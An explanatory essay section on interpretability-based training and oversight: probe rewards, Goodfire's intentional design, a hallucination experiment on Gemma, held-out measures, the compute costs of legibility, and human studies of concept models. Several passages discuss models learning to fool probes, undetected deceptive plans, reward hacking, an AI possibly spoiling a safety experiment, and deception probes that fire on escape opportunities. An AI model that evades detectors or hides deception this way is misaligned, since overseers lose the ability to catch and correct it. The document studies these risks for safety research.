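An interpretability tool reads the AI's beliefs, $b$, and its reading affects the reward. The reward changes only what the AI wants, $w$, while $b$ is trained only to predict the world better. If the tool detects a plan to deceive someone, training makes the AI want that plan less without changing how the AI represents it. Training therefore doesn't directly push the beliefs to become harder to read.

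Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026. Suppose the beliefs already include two deceptive plans, and the tool detects only one. Training the beliefs to predict the world wouldn't create the undetected plan. But if the AI happens to try that plan and gets rewarded, it will be more likely to try it again. Training could also produce such a plan gradually if partial versions of it get some reward. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than doing the same to a language model, and adds that human compassion isn't very reliable either.

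Language models don't have separate weights for beliefs and goals. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits the weights that a training signal can change. But nobody knows whether a model has weights that hold only its goals, or whether a developer could create them without making the model much less capable. Byrnes's proposal therefore depends on a kind of legibility training, because the developer has to train the model to separate beliefs from goals before any reading can safely affect the reward.

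### Choosing what a model learns from each example

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. Goodfire calls this intentional design. Its example is a text that solves maths problems in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate.

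To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder with directions $d_j$ and strengths $z_j$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at token $t$, which shows how changes in the activations there would affect the error. For each direction, Goodfire calculates

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{j,t}\,(d_j \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A large $a_j$, positive or negative, means that the text would have a strong effect on that part of the model. A developer could then read the labels of the affected directions and decide to keep "arithmetic" but not "pirate speech".

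Goodfire admits that the obvious way to do this fails. If the developer removes the pirate direction from the gradient, the model finds another way to represent pirate speech, because doing so still reduces the training loss. Goodfire also accepts that a model will learn to fool a probe if it is trained through that probe. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", which means avoiding methods that oppose what the model learns from the data. It says some methods that follow this principle have held up in its experiments so far.

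The developer can choose only among the changes the autoencoder reveals. If it misses as many features as most of the autoencoders Korznikov and colleagues tested on realistic artificial data did, the filter could miss most of what the model learns from a text.

Critics feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to the companies with the most capable models. Nanda thought those companies were unlikely to adopt them soon, because changing their training software is difficult and risky. A commenter, however, estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, so the talks don't show that OpenAI plans to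 train on internals.

### Rewarding a model with probes on a frozen copy

Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

First they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and check them with web searches. They then trained probes on the activations of the original Gemma to reproduce Gemini's judgements. One probe locates claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model in training is prompted separately to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections.

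The reward for a retraction or correction is a product:

$$R = \text{probe score} \times \text{clarity} \times \text{relevance}$$

The original Gemma scores clarity and relevance. The reward multiplies these scores by the probe's score, so gibberish gets almost no reward even if the probe scores it highly.

The most important choice was to run the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text written by the model in training. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore can't affect the reward unless they change what it writes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

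The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure depends on keeping the probes running after training to flag claims as the model writes. For each flagged claim, the model drafts 32 responses, the system picks one using the reward probes, and the model continues from the amended text.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
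| Seeing corrections in its answer makes the model more careful in the rest of it | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve flagged claims | 13 |

Without the accompanying probes, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less. The original Gemma hallucinated roughly 31% less when it had the same monitoring and its own corrections were inserted into the text, so about half of the headline reduction didn't require the new training. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. The probes still missed 44% of its hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of the ones they caught.

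The probes still worked after training. The system resolved about as many false claims when the reward probes read the trained model's activations as when they read the frozen copy's, though this was tested on only one training run. When the monitoring probes read the trained model as it wrote with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false. This result is weaker evidence, because training never rewarded the model for changing the monitoring probes' scores.

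The frozen copy also makes this experiment a less direct challenge to the taboo than it first seems. Since the reward depends only on the text, the experiment arguably follows Mowshowitz's rule to train only on $X$. The frozen copy and its probes act much like an ordinary reward model, a second network that scores outputs, which companies have used to train language models for years. The developer also loses one of the benefits Nanda hopes for, because a probe that reads only the frozen copy can't show whether the trained model behaved well for the right reasons.

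Hallucinations are also a favourable case, because a model that doesn't know a fact can easily say so and be rewarded for it. That may not be true of a task where deception earns much more reward than honesty. Prasad and colleagues accept that with more training, fooling the probes might become easier than learning the intended behaviour.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A proposal from July 2026 replaces the ban with conditions. The most important is that developers keep out of training some measure of the model's behaviour that isn't closely correlated with the measures they train on. The proposal also favours rewards that don't pass gradients through the probe, limits on how far the model's text can drift from the original model's, and tasks where honest behaviour can earn a high reward. The hallucination experiment meets most of these conditions.

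It is hard to know whether two measures are independent enough. Suppose two lie detectors each catch 90% of a model's lies, and a developer trains against one of them. The lies that remain will mostly be ones that this detector misses, so the other detector's overall accuracy no longer matters much. What matters is

$$P(\text{held-out detector catches a lie} \mid \text{training detector misses it})$$

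This figure is still 90% if the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, but it could be zero if they miss the same cases. A developer can estimate it before training, but training may change it, and a measure can weaken even when nobody trains on it directly.

Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as autoencoders, and testing with slower, more powerful ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. It concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be of each other. Independence is also limited in a model with built-in concepts. A probe on Steerling-8B's hidden state reads the same activations that the concept module decomposes, so it may not be a very independent check on the concepts.

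Developers can also use a reading without including it in the reward. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests tracking a measure of reward hacking during training and stopping when it rises. The developer would then find the tasks the model was exploiting, fix them, and restart training from a point before the hacking began. The model isn't rewarded for a low reading, though hacking that the measure doesn't detect could still develop by chance.

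Even a measure used only for testing gets used up if a developer keeps discarding models until one passes. Another commenter described this with a simple formula. Suppose each newly trained model is aligned with probability $p_a$, misaligned and caught by the test with probability $p_c$, or misaligned and missed with probability $p_u$. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

$$\frac{p_u}{1 - p_c}$$

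With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, this is $0.1/0.7$, or about 14%. Training against the test would be safer only if it produced undetected misaligned models less than 14% of the time. The test can't show how often that happens, so the developer would need a different measure.

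## Measuring the capability cost and the gain in oversight

Developers routinely measure how much capability a model loses when they train it to be legible, but they much less often measure whether its overseers catch more of its mistakes, which is the reason for accepting the loss.

### What to hold equal

A legible model and an ordinary one can differ in size, data, compute and skill at once, so a fair comparison has to hold at least one of these equal. Whatever the developer holds equal, the comparison will miss some of the drawbacks of legibility.

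Comparing models at equal compute is the natural choice for someone with a fixed budget. But researchers usually measure compute by counting arithmetic operations, and models with the same count can differ greatly in training time, as happened with Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant model. The count can also leave out work done before training. For example, Guide Labs counts the operations in its transformer and concept module, but not those its annotator used to label more than a trillion tokens.

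Comparing models trained on the same number of examples makes sense when examples are scarce, as with rare diseases, but it leaves out how many labels each example has. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck matched the ordinary knee grader with about a quarter of the X-rays. Each X-ray had ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck used about 2.75 times as many labels. Radiologists had already recorded the concept labels, but a hospital without any would have to pay for them.

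Comparisons of readability work best between models with equal loss, since a weaker model may be easier to read only because it does less. Gao and colleagues compared circuits this way, but the comparison doesn't account for the far greater compute that their sparse models need. Models with the same average loss can also differ in particular abilities. Guide Labs cites earlier work in which diffusion models ranked differently by loss than on practical tasks.

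A developer should therefore report capability at equal compute and readability at equal capability.

### Converting loss into compute

A loss 1% higher sounds negligible, but it can take a lot of compute to recover. In Guide Labs' ordinary next-token models, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.06:

$$L = a\,C^{-0.06}$$

If a legible model's loss is higher by a fraction $g$, the developer has to multiply its compute by

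$$k = (1+g)^{1/0.06} \approx (1+g)^{16.7}$$

| Loss higher by | Compute needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 times |
| 2% | 1.39 times |
| 5% | 2.25 times |
| 10% | 4.9 times |

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Guide Labs estimated the loss of the same diffusion models in four ways and got exponents from −0.039 to −0.071. Closing a 5% gap in loss takes 3.5 times as much compute at −0.039 and 2.0 times as much at −0.071.

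The simple power law also makes the gap look too cheap for strong models. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however much compute a developer spends. Guide Labs puts this floor at about 1.86 for its ordinary next-token models. Suppose the true curve is

$$L = 1.86 + b\,C^{-0.16}$$

At a loss of 3.0, recovering 1% takes 18% more compute, as before. At a loss of 2.2, most of the remaining loss is unavoidable, and recovering 1% takes about 48% more compute.

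### A fixed offset or a growing cost

If the legible model's loss is 5% higher at every budget, and the simple power law holds, the developer always needs 2.25 times as much compute. This offset is a fixed proportion of the training budget, so it adds \$1.25 million to a \$1 million training run and \$1.25 billion to a \$1 billion one.

The capability gap grows with scale if the legible model's loss falls more slowly. For example, if its exponent is −0.055 instead of −0.060 and the two models start with equal loss, then after a thousandfold increase in compute the legible model's loss is 3.5% higher, and it needs 1.9 times as much compute to match the other model. After a millionfold increase, it needs 3.5 times as much. Small experiments could easily miss this difference in exponents. The 90% intervals around Guide Labs' exponents are ±0.002 to ±0.004, so a difference of 0.005 would be near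 the limit of what its experiments could detect.

Guide Labs expects the concept module's share of the parameters to fall as models grow, from 4% in Steerling-8B to less than 1% in the largest models. That assumes the list of concepts stays the same length. If more capable models need more concepts, the share will fall more slowly. A small share of the parameters also doesn't guarantee a small loss of performance.

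### Who pays

Concept labels can outnumber the labels for the task itself. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model that tells two species of sparrow apart. Its concept detectors learned from 28,470 concept labels, and its final step from 51 labelled birds. Some concept labels also go unused. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) trained a skin-disease model on a dataset with 48 clinical concepts, but kept only the 22 that appeared at least 50 times.

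The developer pays for labels and training, mostly once. If the model also needs more compute for each answer, whoever runs it pays every time, and so do customers if the price goes up. The hospital or laboratory also pays for the time its staff spend reading the model, such as when radiologists check the concepts or researchers spend a day on each circuit.

If legibility training makes a model slightly worse than a rival's, its developer bears most of the loss through lower sales, while much of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to patients, customers and the public. A company may therefore reject the training even when the total benefit exceeds the total cost. A rule requiring it would remove this disadvantage among the developers it covered.

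### Corrections without a person

Papers on concept models often report how much the models' answers improve after "human intervention", but usually no human takes part. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that turns each image into a caption and classifies the caption. To test intervention, the researchers took images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong and automatically added the top concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. But choosing that concept requires knowing the right answer, and a person who already knew it wouldn't need the model. The test shows that the classifier responds to its concepts, but it doesn't show that a person would notice the mistake.

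Guide Labs reports that controlling Steerling-8B's concepts cut the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%. It says fine-tuning an ordinary Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect. One of the company's two techniques replaces the harmful prompt's concept activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Doing the same to a harmless prompt would presumably also produce a refusal, but the company gives no figures for harmless prompts. The result is evidence that the concepts can control the output, but it doesn't show that a person reading them would have found the problem or that post-hoc tools would have done worse.

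### A transparent model that people corrected less

The best-known test of whether people oversee a readable model better is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. For nearly every apartment, all participants got the same prediction, so differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

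People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. The weights showed the cause of the error, yet people who could see them corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

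The likely reason is information overload. In one of the later experiments, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, which included a note that certain apartments were unusual, the difference between the transparent and opaque models almost disappeared. So an overseer should probably form her own view first, and software should flag unusual cases for her.

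These were online workers doing a short task, and a trained auditor might do better. But eight weights are very few compared with the up to 160 concept contributions that Steerling-8B can present for each token.

### People correcting concept models

Furby and colleagues gave their skin-disease model to 12 people with expertise in dermatology, each of whom diagnosed ten images. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to concept values, and only 14 of those changes altered the model's diagnosis. The experts who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others were right 78.0% of the time. The groups were too small for this comparison to be very informative, and no group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

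In a larger study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Players who saw the model's concepts chose better moves than players who saw only its advice. With the more accurate model, for example, they were right 91% of the time instead of 85%. Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further, though they agreed with the model more often when they made edits (87% of the time, against 77%). The researchers warn that some of this extra trust was misplaced.

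People's edits usually made the skin model's concepts more accurate, but not its diagnoses. One possible reason is that people correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues showed that this can make an answer worse even when every correction is right.

The most informative study so far is by Bogani and colleagues, who randomly assigned each of 705 people to one of four kinds of help. About half judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the rest identified sparrows. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. The table shows how often people were right.

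| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts people could edit | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw concepts did better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

The two emails that the model got wrong matter most for oversight. On these, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This result is encouraging but only just statistically significant, and the sparrow study didn't reproduce it. The averages in that study imply that people with no help identified about 69% of the birds the model got wrong. The figure was about 55% for people who saw only the model's answer and 50% for those who also saw fixed concepts. With editable concepts, it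 was 60%. Rounding could shift the calculated figures by four or five points, and none of these differences was significant. Still, the overall improvement on sparrows seems to have come from people following the model when it was right, with no sign that they caught more of its mistakes.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But this undoes the random assignment, because the people who edited may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This only partly answers the objection, because care may matter more on an unfamiliar task like the sparrow one.

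The sparrow task was also unusually favourable to a concept model. It had only six concepts, and the researchers picked photographs in which all six were clearly visible. Even so, people changed only 33% of the concept values that were wrong (and 5% of those that were right). Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when the task is hard for people, the concepts are easy to check, and people are willing to use them.

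### Finding a false cue

If a model has learned the wrong rule, such as grading knees by a scanner mark, correcting individual cases won't fix it. An overseer has to notice the false cue and recognise it as a fault.

People may not rate an AI lower when its explanations suggest that it relies on something irrelevant, even after a warning. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether a person near a railway was in danger. It explained each judgement with five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background, this suggested that the AI was relying on that irrelevant detail. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI wouldn't cope with new images. Yet 40 of the 59 rated the AI about equally whether the backgrounds matched or varied, 14 preferred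 matching backgrounds, and only five preferred varied ones.

The participants were rating how well the AI did its job, and might have done better if the researchers had asked them to look for faults. Earlier studies found that people can spot a false cue, such as a watermark on a medical image, when an explanation isolates it. A concept layer that lists "background" by name should help for the same reason.

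*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested a case of this kind. In one of its datasets, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. Six people marked the model's concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers then removed these concepts and retrained the model.

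Ordinary retraining can bring the false cue back through other concepts, so the researchers gave more weight to birds in unusual places. They made a copy of the data with the bird labels shuffled, which breaks the link between bird and background, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that an example came from the shuffled copy. Each example's weight is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

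A waterbird on grass is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy, so it might have $\eta = 0.8$ and a weight of 4. A waterbird on a lake might have $\eta = 0.4$ and a weight of two-thirds. They also blended pictures of the marked concepts into typical training images to make the background a less reliable clue.

The table shows each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. One model used concepts described in words, and the other used patches of training images.

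| Stage | Concepts in words | Image patches |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Then the new retraining method | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Removing the false cues from the model with verbal concepts worsened its worst-case performance. That model had only 10 to 30 concepts, and the researchers suspect it had relied so heavily on backgrounds that it had learned little about the birds. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

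This is the clearest evidence so far that people can use named concepts to repair a model. But the six people had instructions to look for false cues, so the study doesn't show how often they would have suspected any without that prompt. Results for the verbal model varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. When a language model marked the concepts instead, the worst-case accuracy was 58.3%, so a named list may be useful even without a human reader. Nobody tried to find the same cue in an ordinary model with post-hoc tools.

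### Whether the evidence would persuade anyone

An overseer who finds something alarming inside a model may still have to convince executives or a regulator to withdraw a profitable product. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to be enough. "Legible" in the title means convincing to other people.

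Greenblatt imagines a tool, trained to report honestly what an AI expects to happen, which reports that a proposed action will have terrible consequences and that this is probably no accident. People can't see how the action would cause those consequences, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that this would prompt a strong response, even if theory and experiments supported the tool extremely well. The same goes for a deception probe that fires more when the AI gets a fake opportunity to escape. To justify something as costly as withdrawing a model, the evidence must come at least partly from behaviour that people can understand.

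Greenblatt also describes how internal evidence could help. It could lead researchers to an input on which the AI does something plainly bad. In a small example of this, the bracket-counting circuit led researchers to the long lists on which the model failed. However, enough searching might make any model look bad. Internal evidence could also help researchers interpret ambiguous behaviour, for example when an AI has spoiled a safety experiment, perhaps deliberately. Staff who trust the evidence could change how they use the model without convincing anyone else, and a company could commit in advance to act if a particular detector fires.

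One commenter took the argument as a challenge to explain such findings better. Legibility training might make that easier, because anyone can see an answer change after an edit to a named concept, whereas a probe's score means little to a non-specialist. But people may not act on what they understand. In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-fact model than in the opaque eight-fact one, but did not follow it more closely. Researchers could test Greenblatt's prediction about how decision-makers would react by giving them the same finding with and without an example of bad behaviour.

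### A fairer comparison

Participants in these human studies had no post-hoc tools for reading an ordinary model, so the studies don't show what legibility training adds beyond such tools. Researchers could test this better by planting faults in both legibility-trained and ordinary models and measuring how many overseers find.

With knee X-rays, the researchers could add a small scanner mark to most of the severe cases in the training data, then train ordinary and bottleneck models on that data. Adding the mark to new X-rays would show how strongly each model relied on it. If the bottleneck model resisted the false cue, that would be a benefit, but the researchers should record it separately from fault detection and compare models with equally strong faults. Some faults should also be hard to see in the concept layer, for example because they affect only an unlabelled channel, since the test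 would otherwise favour the legible model.

The researchers would randomly assign radiologists to one of three set-ups, with equal training and time:

- an ordinary model that they can test only by trying inputs;
- the same model with the best post-hoc tools, including probes trained on the bottleneck's concept labels;
- the bottleneck model with its concept display, editing controls and the same post-hoc tools.

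If the bottleneck needs 18% more compute for legibility training, the researchers should give the group with post-hoc tools the cost of that compute to spend on better tools or a stronger ordinary model. They should count everyone assigned to the bottleneck in the results, including people who never edit a concept. They should also compare people's edits with random ones, which did about as well as deliberate edits in Basu and colleagues' test of Steerling-8B.

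Half the models should have no planted fault, and the radiologists shouldn't know which. A simple score is the share of faulty models they flag minus the share of clean ones. Radiologists who flag 70% of the faulty models and 50% of the clean ones score 20 points, while those who flag 60% and 20% score 40. To meet Greenblatt's standard, a flag should count as a detection only if the radiologist can also produce an X-ray on which the fault changes the grade.

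Such a study would have to be fairly large. If each person judges one faulty model, the study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of faults found. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 in each group. A study with twelve dermatologists could detect only a very large effect. Researchers could save time by having each person judge several models, though someone who has found one scanner mark will probably look for others.
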